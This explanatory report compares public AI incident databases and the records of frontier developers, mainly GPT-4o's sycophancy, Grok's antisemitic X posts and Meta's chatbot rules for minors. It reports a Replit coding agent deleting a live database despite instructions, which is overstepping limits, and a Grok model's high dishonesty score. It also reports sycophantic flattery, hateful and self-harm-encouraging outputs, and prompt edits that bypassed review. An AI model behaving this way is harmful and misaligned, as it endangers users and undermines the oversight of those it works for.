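# Public Incident Records of Frontier AI Developers, 2023–2025: A Comparison

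## What counts as an AI incident and who keeps the record

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly caused, or nearly caused, harm to people, property or the environment. Between 2023 and 2025, the companies that build the most capable AI models each accumulated a public record of such incidents. The records differ in the number and severity of incidents and in how well the company responded. Some developers could be more careful than others. The differences could also come mainly from how many people use each product, since more users create more chances for something to go wrong and are more likely to notice when it does.

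This comparison centres on three episodes from 2025. In April OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users. In July Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, where it answers people publicly. In August Reuters revealed internal Meta rules that allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with minors.

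### The terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public catalogue that volunteers edit, mostly from news reports. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives editors a five-part test: there must be a specific event; it must involve an identifiable AI system; the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without that system; the harm or near miss must go beyond ordinary inconvenience; and at least one source must support the essentials. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a case that easily passes, in which a Waymo robotaxi reportedly drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and ended up in a waterway. A chatbot's wrong answer usually fails the test if nobody relies on it. Editors file such cases as product errors or "AI issues", their term for harms that have yet to occur.

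The three central episodes do not fit this test equally well. Grok's posts were public and had an obvious target. Meta's document was a rule, which an editor following the guide strictly would classify as an issue until someone linked it to a conversation that hurt a child. The GPT-4o update reached many people, but Atherton and McGregor, writing about service outages, warn editors that scale alone is not harm.

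The developer is the organisation that built the AI system, and the deployer is the organisation or person that put it to use where the incident happened. When a court sanctioned a lawyer in *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines* over citation errors from ChatGPT, OpenAI was the developer and the lawyer was the deployer. One company is often both developer and deployer, as OpenAI and Meta are with their own chatbots.

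In a behaviour incident, the model's output or action is the failure. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) gives the example of Google's Gemini chatbot, which told a student to die in November 2024. In a misuse incident, a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. For example, Google has alleged that a group called Outsider Enterprise used Gemini to build phishing sites for text-message scams. A self-disclosed incident became public because the developer reported it. In February 2025, OpenAI announced that it had found "Peer Review", a surveillance operation linked to the Chinese state that monitored critics on Western social media. According to the AI Incident Database's *OpenAI models* page, somebody had allegedly used OpenAI's technology to debug the system's code, while the system apparently ran on Llama, Meta's openly downloadable model. Peer Review is therefore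 both a misuse incident and a self-disclosed one, and it involves two developers, of which only OpenAI disclosed it.

### Where a chatbot can fail

Behaviour incidents can start at several layers, because developers build chatbots in stages. The developer first trains a base model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, which gives it knowledge and fluency but no particular way of behaving. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. People write example answers, people or other models rate competing answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. If flattering answers score well, the model learns to flatter. The company also writes a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The company can rewrite this prompt in an afternoon and change the chatbot's behaviour for everyone without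 new training. The final layer is the product built around the model, which includes the app, the filters that block some outputs, the age checks, the memory of past chats, and the choice between a private window and a public feed.

News reports seldom contain enough technical detail to show which layer failed. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) accept this criticism of the AIID in *From Incidents to Insights*, after reviewing 962 of its incidents. They argue that the database is more useful for studying how people and institutions react to failures than for learning how to prevent them through engineering.

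### Three records

Researchers have used the AI Incident Database (AIID) more than any other record for questions about developers. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, its founder, McGregor (2026), dates the start of the work to late 2018 and names aviation as the model, an industry that grew safer by archiving and studying its accidents. The Responsible AI Collaborative now runs the database. By mid-November 2026, the numbering on its front page had reached 1828.

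Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, through a web form. An editor checks it against the five-part test and then decides whether it describes a new event, which is the decision that most affects the count. Editors add a second newspaper's story, a later lawsuit, a regulator's inquiry or an apology to the existing entry. They may record a separate event with the same system, similar causes and similar harms as a "variant" of the earlier incident. A coordinated campaign can be a single incident, although editors may open another entry for any part that has its own date, victim or consequence. In March 2025, Richards and colleagues found between 1 and 58 reports attached to each incident.

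The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository has a wider remit because it also includes systems that caused controversy. AIAAIC describes it as an independent, open, public-interest initiative. People select the entries here too. Turri and Dzombak, in *Why We Need to Know More* (2022), compared the fields of the two databases and found that AIAAIC recorded an "operator" where the AIID recorded a system developer and a responsible party, which makes AIAAIC a weaker source on who built each system.

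The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs largely without human selection. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps in use since November 2024:

1. A news-intelligence service, Event Registry, processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into an "event", and passes on the events that involve AI.
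2. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, discards what looks irrelevant. The larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated events.
3. The same two models sort the individual articles. If most of the articles get a different label from the event, the event takes theirs.
4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary. It then compares the new event with the ten most similar ones on file and decides whether to merge them.

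The OECD's monitor collects articles on an event for four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event, so a scandal that stays in the news for weeks can become several entries. An AIID editor would keep adding those reports to one entry. The OECD's definition of harm also covers breaches of intellectual property rights, and one of the newest items in early December 2026 was a Dutch data company's lawsuit against OpenAI over training data. At that point the OECD listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards.

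Allmendinger and colleagues merged all three records. They used language models to screen the OECD's items for actual harm and to group duplicates, and they counted each harmful event or episode once, together with any later lawsuits. That left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026, of which 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC combined and 6,129 from the OECD monitor. Much of the OECD's list must therefore be hazards, repeats, false alarms or events also in the other two databases. The total number of AI incidents depends mostly on how an incident is defined and how records are merged.

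### The MIT tracker

The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies incidents from the AIID rather than collecting its own. It has taken 1,600 entries, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* page. The firm Arcola AI operates the pipeline, in which a language model uses the reports on each incident to label the kind of risk (seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains), the cause, the risk level under the EU's AI Act and the severity of the harm.

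It is partly unclear how far those labels can be trusted. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research classified ten incidents independently and then settled their disagreements. The team compared eight language models with the settled answers. On severity, cause and the seven broad domains, several models matched those answers at least as well as the two reviewers had matched each other. But the reviewers' agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The team rates that as only "fair", and ten incidents is a very small sample. Ranking developers by the tracker's severity scores would therefore rely on a judgement that two informed people, reading the same reports, do not reliably share.

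The broad labels are more useful, and they show how little of the AIID concerns chatbots misbehaving on their own. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview* places 35% of all incidents, and 57% of those from 2025, in the malicious actors domain. Of the 426 cases in that domain, 329 are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

### Published counts by developer

Three published counts are relevant to the developers compared here. The oldest is probably the undated one on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Alleged Developers* page. The news site Cybernews reviewed the AIID's 2025 incidents, and TechRound reported the results. The newest, from November 2026, is by Allmendinger and colleagues.

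| Count | What it covers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | AIID incidents since 2015 whose developer is among the ten most often reported | OpenAI 14%, Meta 10% |
| Cybernews, via TechRound | AIID incidents of 2025 that name a tool | ChatGPT 35; Grok, Claude and Gemini 11 each |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | 9,001 incidents from three databases, 2016 to September 2026 | Alphabet first, OpenAI second; among companies outside US securities filings, TikTok, Anthropic and X follow OpenAI |

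OpenAI ranks at or near the top in every row, but the figures need careful interpretation. The MIT percentages probably don't cover ten named companies, because the eight below Meta would then have to average 9.5% each without any of them passing Meta's 10%. More likely, "unknown" is one of the ten categories, since the same page lists the developer as unknown in almost half of all incidents. OpenAI's share of the incidents with a named developer would then be closer to a quarter. Meta's figure goes back to 2015, so it presumably includes years of Facebook and Instagram incidents unrelated to chatbots.

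CIOL, a technology news site, reports 346 incidents for 2025. The four chatbots in the Cybernews count account for at most 68 of them, about a fifth, and most incidents are not linked to a named tool. Alphabet ranks first in the merged data, but its ranking includes incidents from everything the company owns. One is a change to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, which is unrelated to how carefully Google built Gemini. Grok's position is hard to determine from the same list because xAI built the chatbot and X carried its posts.

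Incidents with no named developer also affect the comparison. AIID editors must not guess who made a tool from the look of an image or a company's market share. Scammers rarely disclose which generator they used, and Richards and colleagues found that deepfakes made up 80% of the incidents where both developer and deployer were unknown. Misuse therefore reaches a developer's record mainly when somebody names the tool, and sometimes the developer does so itself. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists OpenAI reports on malicious use of its models from February 2024 to October 2025. Companies that publish such reports add entries to their own records, which companies that never look for misuse do not.

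### What news-based records miss

Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure, meaning the amount of use in which harm could occur. Even with such a measure, the counts would still depend on what the press tends to cover and what contributors tend to add to the database.

Journalists cover what is surprising or controversial, and Richards and colleagues note that the AIID draws almost exclusively on English-language media. An outrageous statement in English by a famous chatbot is therefore much more likely to be recorded than a dull, repeated harm inside a private company or in a language that few editors read. Atherton told TIME that all the world's reporting captures "a fraction of the lived realities" of people who experience AI harms. Companies know of many more cases, but McGregor points out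 that a written account of a harm would be useful to a plaintiff's lawyer. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to securities filings, the company involved had reported 33 in a filing.

A few people submit most of the reports. Richards and colleagues found that a handful of contributors had each submitted hundreds, while most had submitted one. The top contributors were current or former AIID editors. One prolific submitter described searching for more articles on an incident until new ones stopped adding anything or time ran out. The number of reports on an incident is therefore a bad measure of how much attention it received.

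A single editor's choices can also change the totals. Between May and July 2026 the AIID added 148 entries, and about fifteen of them concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton explains that reports of manipulated election videos there led him to local coverage and then to older stories. He says the batch also has a cluster of older chatbot harms, and warns against using either cluster to measure how often harm occurred or involved a particular company. Five consecutive entries, Incidents 1487 to 1491, link ChatGPT to killings, stabbings or plans for violence, and four of them are dated 2025. OpenAI's count for 2025 therefore rose by four in mid-2026, when an editor added these older cases.

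Finally, each entry adds one to the count, however many people the incident affected. In Incident 1477, scammers reportedly used an AI-generated picture of a missing puppy to get money for vet's bills from a couple in Florida. In Incident 1824, a ring in Taiwan allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. A model update that changed the answers of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would also count as one entry.

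## Four explanations of why the developers' records differ

The records could differ because of how much care developers take, how many users they have, what kind of product they offer, and who sees it fail. Sceptics doubt that public counts can rank developers at all. People who hold these different views have seldom argued with one another directly. Most of the arguments about care come from researchers at rival companies and from journalists, while the arguments about scale and those of the sceptics come mainly from papers on measurement.

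### Care

On this view, some companies test less, release sooner and repeat their mistakes. Its best-known statements date from July 2025, when Grok made antisemitic posts and xAI released a new model, Grok 4, without a system card, the report in which a developer describes a model's safety tests, limitations and dangers. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, called the affair "completely irresponsible", according to Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified*. Barak wrote that Grok offered advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods, and that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training.

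Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, acknowledged that Google and OpenAI had problems too, since both had released models before publishing their system cards. But he wrote that they "at least do something, anything to assess safety pre-deployment and document findings", and that xAI did not.

Barak and Marks both worked for competitors, as Barak acknowledged, but their complaint doesn't rest only on rivals' customs. Nolan (2025) notes in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI had promised transparency about risk assessments when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Even if xAI ran such tests, they would probably not have caught a chatbot praising Hitler,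 because they check for things like whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

The case against xAI also relies on repeated incidents. In February 2025 Grok briefly refused to use sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that the employee came from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. That is a weak defence, because a company where one person can make such a change alone lacks a review step, whatever that person's background.

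xAI later wrote down a limit for itself and then exceeded it. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the coding model Grok Code Fast 1 had a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on a test called MASK, while the company's framework required less than 50%. For most of 2025 xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, against dozens at OpenAI and other rivals, according to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation. The gap in documentation has since narrowed. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of control, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation.

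OpenAI faces a similar charge. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that before OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update, staff who checked its tone thought it felt off. The company also had no finished test for sycophancy, though Anthropic had developed one in 2022. But Fortune (2025) cited experts who consider sycophancy an industry-wide problem that may require deeper changes in how developers train models. If they are right, more care at OpenAI would have reduced the sycophancy without eliminating it.

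### Scale

A system that is used more will have more failures, even if it is equally reliable. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, point out that a self-driving fleet that drives more miles has more chances to crash, and they extend this to any AI system that serves more users or more varied settings. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, argue that a raw incident count combines how readily people report incidents, how much the system is used and how often that use causes harm, so a rise in the count could come from any of them.

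Their main example concerns conversations in which people in the United States turn to a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues combined OpenAI's published figures with estimates of web traffic and user numbers:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations seeking such support | about 4 million | about 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | about 2.4 million | about 4 million |

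Harmful conversations rose by about two thirds, while the share that went wrong fell from roughly 60% to a third. Someone who saw only the number of harmful conversations would have concluded that chatbots were getting more dangerous. The estimate is rough, and Mengesha and colleagues' model gives a 59% probability that exposure rose while harm per use fell. They also assume that every chatbot behaves like ChatGPT, so the estimate can't be used to compare developers. Google, for example, had published no equivalent figures for Gemini.

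*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares incidents with usage across the whole industry. Its incident index combines AI Incident Database entries, lawsuits, and moderation figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. That index roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while the paper's usage index grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by more than 80% over the period.

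In the simplest version of the scale explanation, reliability and reporting stay constant, so incidents should have grown about as fast as use. They grew more slowly, so either the models became safer or people reported a shrinking share of the failures. Trout and colleagues favour the view that safety improved, but they also suspect that underreporting to the AIID is growing. Growth was closer to proportional in their one comparison within a single company, where OpenAI's moderation figures rose 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 and daily ChatGPT messages rose 5.8-fold. However, moderation figures also rise when a company looks harder for violations.

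OpenAI cited its scale when it withdrew the GPT-4o update, writing in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". At that scale, even a small percentage of users is a large number of people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI later found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. A chatbot with the same rate and a hundredth of the users would have 5,600 such people, and might never attract a newspaper investigation.

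The remark about preferences is less convincing as an explanation of the update itself. In the same post, OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term user feedback. That training decision would have produced a flattering model even with five million users. Scale explains how many people the model reached, and perhaps how quickly complaints arrived.

### Product and audience

Many people can see what a chatbot posts in public. Common Sense Media (2026), which reviews technology for families, pointed out in a risk assessment that Grok's output on X can go viral. David Thiel, former chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told Siddiqui and colleagues that sexual images spread at unprecedented speed and scale after xAI merged its image-editing tools into X in December 2025.

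The user is often the only witness to a private conversation with a chatbot, and may not realise that anything is wrong. In March 2025 OpenAI's leaders began receiving puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries eventually found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalised and three died. Harms like these may become public only when a family, a lawyer or a reporter pieces the conversations together.

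Companion chatbots add another kind of failure, emotional dependency. xAI instructed Ani, its anime-style companion, to expect "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" from users and to be extremely jealous. Barak complained that Grok's companion mode tries to amplify the worst existing problems of emotional dependency. Dependency develops slowly, which keeps it out of the databases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that such harms rarely produce a single event that someone can report.

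The age of the audience matters too, so adjusting only for the number of users is not enough. Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented personas, had 45 million monthly users in 2025, a small fraction of ChatGPT's audience. But such platforms are popular with teenagers, and Mengesha and colleagues note that most of the high-profile suicides in which a chatbot allegedly played a role involve teenagers.

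When a coding tool fails, the harm may be lost data, and a paying customer may witness it. In July 2025 a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. xAI cited the difference between products to defend Grok Code Fast 1, saying the model's dishonesty score was not a serious concern because the company did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. The LessWrong post criticizes leaving coding agents out of an assessment of loss of control. A difference between products can explain a failure, but a company can also use it to excuse missing its own standard.

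### Scepticism about counts

The Replit case comes from a catalogue of 487 failures and security flaws in AI agents, which are systems that act through tools as well as answer questions. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) describe the catalogue in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They state that none of their counts estimates prevalence or vendor risk, and that counts "track who publishes".

Their data include 199 records in which someone found a security flaw and disclosed it responsibly, or a vendor described a concrete threat. Only two of these involved real harm, compared with 87 of the 92 records that describe failures without an attacker. A company that invites outsiders to look for flaws or publishes misuse reports therefore adds to its own record, mostly with entries that involve no harm. The choice of sources also matters a great deal. In the main group of 336 records, 24% involved real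 harm, but excluding the ten websites that supplied the most records raises the figure to 40%.

Compulsory reporting would help, but it would not settle why the records differ. California long required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report their mileage and each "disengagement", when the automated system stopped driving. Lin and colleagues note that the state's motor vehicle department does not present these reports as comparisons between companies, because each company chose its own vehicles, routes and conditions. Chatbot records have no comparable measure of use. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that these records also overrepresent large, English-speaking companies because they rely on the press.

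These objections apply to counts but not to other evidence. An internal warning can show what a company knew, and researchers can ask every chatbot the same question. Kumar and colleagues recommend their registry for studying how failures happen. Someone can accept all their objections to counting and still think xAI was careless in July 2025.

### Is the choice of product a matter of care?

The explanations overlap because companies choose what to build and how fast to grow. Trout and colleagues borrow a distinction from law and economics between the level of care and the level of activity. A driver can reduce the risk of an accident by driving more carefully or driving less. An AI developer can likewise test a companion chatbot more thoroughly, offer it to fewer people, or decide not to build it.

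Both OpenAI and xAI have pursued heavier use. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. At xAI, Musk promoted a measure of how long people spend talking to Grok, called "user active seconds". Heavier use may also make each user's experience worse. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use it more, so this doesn't prove that the use caused the harm. If it did, a company that encouraged longer conversations would raise both the exposure and the harm rate.

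Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, thinks such choices reflect how much care a developer takes. In 2020 the company was supplying its technology to Replika, an app for creating AI friends. When Krueger tested the technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She later told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

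Some of her colleagues argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI still makes a related argument. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company pays attention to whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful. The company calls its aim "healthy engagement". Many users value a warm chatbot, and some complained that they had lost a friend when OpenAI made its default model less validating in August 2025.

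An appeal to adults' freedom can't justify a product for children. According to internal documents covered in Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to companion chatbots after safety staff had warned that the chatbots were capable of sexual interactions. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" but that Meta's generative AI leaders had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* also says that he opposed explicit conversations with minors. Meta accuses New Mexico's attorney general, who obtained the documents, of cherry-picking them.

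A company that releases a product without dealing with a specific danger its own staff identified has failed to take care, however well its engineers did their work. Merely having more users than its rivals, or younger ones, isn't careless. Dividing incidents by users, or comparing only similar products, can make the comparison fairer by removing differences in size and type, but it also removes any carelessness in choosing which products to release. If developers looked equal after such an adjustment, that would be some evidence about their engineering but very little about their choice of products.

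### What each explanation predicts

Testing chatbots on identical prompts separates care from scale most clearly, because the number of users does not affect how a chatbot answers a fixed question. Companies' responses to incidents are harder to interpret. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its self-driving vehicles after an accident in October 2023, and Snap added safeguards to its My AI chatbot. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute changes like these to pressure from regulators, courts or the press, so a quick fix may reflect that pressure as much as the company's care.

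| Explanation | Frequency per user | Results on identical prompts | Causes | Recurrence | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Care | Higher at less careful developers | Lasting gaps between developers, even for similar products | Missing tests, ignored warnings, unreviewed changes | Similar failures return at the same company | Less careful developers explain little and repair only the symptom |
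| Scale | Roughly equal | Roughly equal | Rare failures that testing before release is unlikely to catch | Repeats increase with use at every company | No consistent difference in quality |
| Product and audience | Varies by product, even within one company | Similar for the underlying models, different once personas and public posting come in | Features such as public feeds, companions and access to tools | Continues until the company changes the feature or the audience | Fastest when the failure is public |
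| Scepticism | Public counts can't establish it | Any gaps need not match the ranking by incidents | Known mainly where someone investigated and published | Apparent repeats may reflect continued press attention | Published explanations partly reflect each company's disclosure policy |

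## Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025

People on X can tag @grok in a post and get a short public reply. Grok's best-known failure happened in these replies, after xAI made two changes within a few days. The company rewrote the bot's published instructions over the weekend of 4 July 2025, and updated some of the code around the model late the following Monday. How much each change contributed is still partly unclear.

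### From the new instructions to the apology

Elon Musk had been complaining about Grok for weeks. In June, he accused the chatbot of "parroting legacy media" and asked X users for politically incorrect but true statements to train it on (Czopek, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, 2025). The replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. It is unclear whether xAI trained any model on these replies.

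On Friday 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over the weekend two new instructions appeared in Grok's system prompt, which xAI publishes on the code-sharing site GitHub. The first was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. The second was not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, "as long as they are well substantiated", as quoted by State of Digital Publishing. Some accounts leave out that condition, which matters because the instruction as written doesn't encourage praise of Hitler.

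The code update followed at about 11 PM Pacific time on Monday 7 July. xAI later said the update had unexpectedly brought back a set of retired instructions.

In July 2025, a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg drew attention for calling children who had died in floods at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". In an exchange reproduced by the technology news site Maginative, a user asked Grok to identify the person in a screenshot. Grok named Steinberg and added "every damn time" about the surname, a phrase from an antisemitic meme. When another user asked which historical figure would best deal with the problem, Grok chose Hitler, and it later wrote approvingly of rounding people up and of camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game Wolfenstein 3D. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper,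 2025), members of Congress complained that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

xAI disabled the reply function at about 3:13 PM Pacific time, some 16 hours after the update. At around the same time Grok's account blamed "an earlier model iteration" for the posts, which matches none of the later explanations. The first company statement came within the next hour. In it, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reports, xAI promised to remove the posts and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok published it.

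On 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please, according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025). Late that evening he launched Grok 4, as xAI had planned before the posts, and compared its intelligence to that of a postgraduate in every subject. On 12 July, xAI apologized for Grok's "horrific behavior" and gave a technical explanation.

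### Instructions, code or training

In that explanation xAI blamed the code update and called it "independent of the underlying language model". The update had attached eleven retired instructions to what the model received. Most look harmless, such as a rule against promising to change a user's account. xAI's engineers then ran ablations, which means removing parts of the input and checking whether the behaviour changes. They singled out three instructions:

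- be blunt, even at the risk of offending the politically correct;
- pick up the tone and context of the user's post and answer in kind;
- sound like a person, and make the reply engaging.

When someone tags Grok, it processes the earlier posts in the thread along with its instructions. Two of these three lines were instructions to match the thread and be entertaining. A reply that matched a hateful thread would also be hateful, and the line about causing offence removed a reason to avoid such a reply. xAI said that Grok reinforced whatever leanings users had already brought out, including hate speech.

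The timing supports this account. The published instructions had been in force since about 6 July, but the posts that made headlines came on 8 July, within hours of the code update. However, according to the Associated Press' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* (2025), Grok also repeated the trope that Jews run Hollywood at some point after Musk's announcement on 4 July. If Grok wrote that before 11 PM on 7 July, the code update can't have caused it, and the published instructions are a more likely cause.

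Echoing users doesn't fully explain the posts either. In the Steinberg exchange, the user only asked who was in a screenshot, and Grok brought up the surname without being asked about it. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) notes that some replies contained Nazi references without prompting. Musk's remark about compliance therefore puts too much blame on users.

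xAI published the text of the retired instructions but not the results of its ablations. Its statement also leaves out the "politically incorrect" line, so outsiders can't tell whether the old instructions would have done the same damage without it. Nor were all of them very old. One told Grok that it was "extremely skeptical" and did not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media. The same wording appears in the prompt described in *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, a report from May 2025. At least part of the "deprecated" text had been xAI's public policy two months earlier.

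The instructions also can't explain the content of the posts. None of the lines mentions Jewish surnames or Hitler, so the model must have learned the meme in training or from posts it read on X. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, which owns the fact-checking site PolitiFact, told Czopek that Grok had trained partly on X posts, but also that a single sentence in a prompt can fundamentally change a chatbot's answers. Musk blamed training more than his company did. On the day of the apology, he wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

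Both accounts can be true if the code update triggered the posts and the antisemitic content came from training. "Independent of the underlying language model" would then describe the update but not the whole failure, since a model with stronger post-training might have refused to produce the posts despite the update.

Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, told the Associated Press that the posts probably came from a "soft launch" of Grok 4. She said that fixing the problem would probably require retraining, and called filters and prompt changes "Band-Aids". Little evidence supports the soft launch explanation. xAI blamed the code update, and Czopek describes the model that Grok 4 replaced on 9 July as Grok 3.

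Later events gave more support to her doubts about prompt changes. On 15 July, xAI acknowledged two new problems in a note that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces, with a link to the changed prompt. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said. xAI changed the prompt again, and a version reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025) told Grok to reject its own earlier inappropriate posts if they appeared in search results. For Grok's tendency to copy Musk, however, xAI wrote that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works" (The Decoder, 2025).

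The Decoder reported that, in a New York Times test, xAI's prompt updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions by 11 July, especially on government and the economy. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left.

The code update is therefore the best-supported trigger for the worst posts, though the evidence for this comes largely from xAI's own account. That evidence can't show how much the line in the published prompt contributed, or whether a differently trained model would have avoided such posts. Tests that give different models the same prompt are better evidence on the second point.

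None of these possible causes depends on how many people use Grok, but it did matter that strangers could bait the bot in public. Twitter users did this to Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 and had it praising Hitler within a day of its release, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Tay should have made it obvious that telling a public bot to mirror the tone of users' posts was risky.

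### Reactions in Turkey, Poland and the United States

Grok had also insulted politicians in other countries. On 9 July a court in Ankara restricted it for insulting President Erdoğan, the republic's founder Atatürk and religious values. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) describes a block on some of Grok's content, though some reports called it a ban on Grok. The legal scholar Yaman Akdeniz said about 50 posts were blocked, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). A second order in September covered Grok's entire X account, but the account was still accessible when Nazli reported the ruling in *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account* (2025).

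Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said he would report Grok to the European Commission, which can fine platforms under EU law. Daily Sabah reports that the chatbot had made offensive comments about Polish politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk. Gawkowski described the posts as a new level of hate speech, "controlled by algorithms".

Sixteen members of Congress from both parties signed a letter to Musk dated 21 July. They asked which tests xAI ran before updates, whether it had followed a different process for the July update, and whether any test had revealed the problem beforehand. They also asked what had happened to the checks xAI had promised in May.

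### Earlier failures and the promised safeguards

In July, a change to Grok's instructions embarrassed xAI for the third time in six months. The first was the February instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users found it by asking Grok to show its reasoning. Igor Babuschkin said xAI had reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out, and that Musk had no part in it. He did not announce any new check on who could edit the prompt in the replies that Czopek quotes.

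In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball, animals and taxes. xAI said that an employee had bypassed its code review and altered the prompt, according to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*. The explanation is believable because independent researchers have since produced similar answers by putting such an instruction before ordinary questions, as State of Digital Publishing notes.

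xAI blamed the same edit when Grok questioned whether the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. That is harder to accept. Grok had written that it was "skeptical" of figures cited by "mainstream sources", which closely resembles the line in xAI's own published prompt. An instruction that the company had approved may have contributed.

After the May incident, xAI promised to prevent anyone from changing Grok's prompt without review, to monitor Grok constantly, and to publish the prompts.

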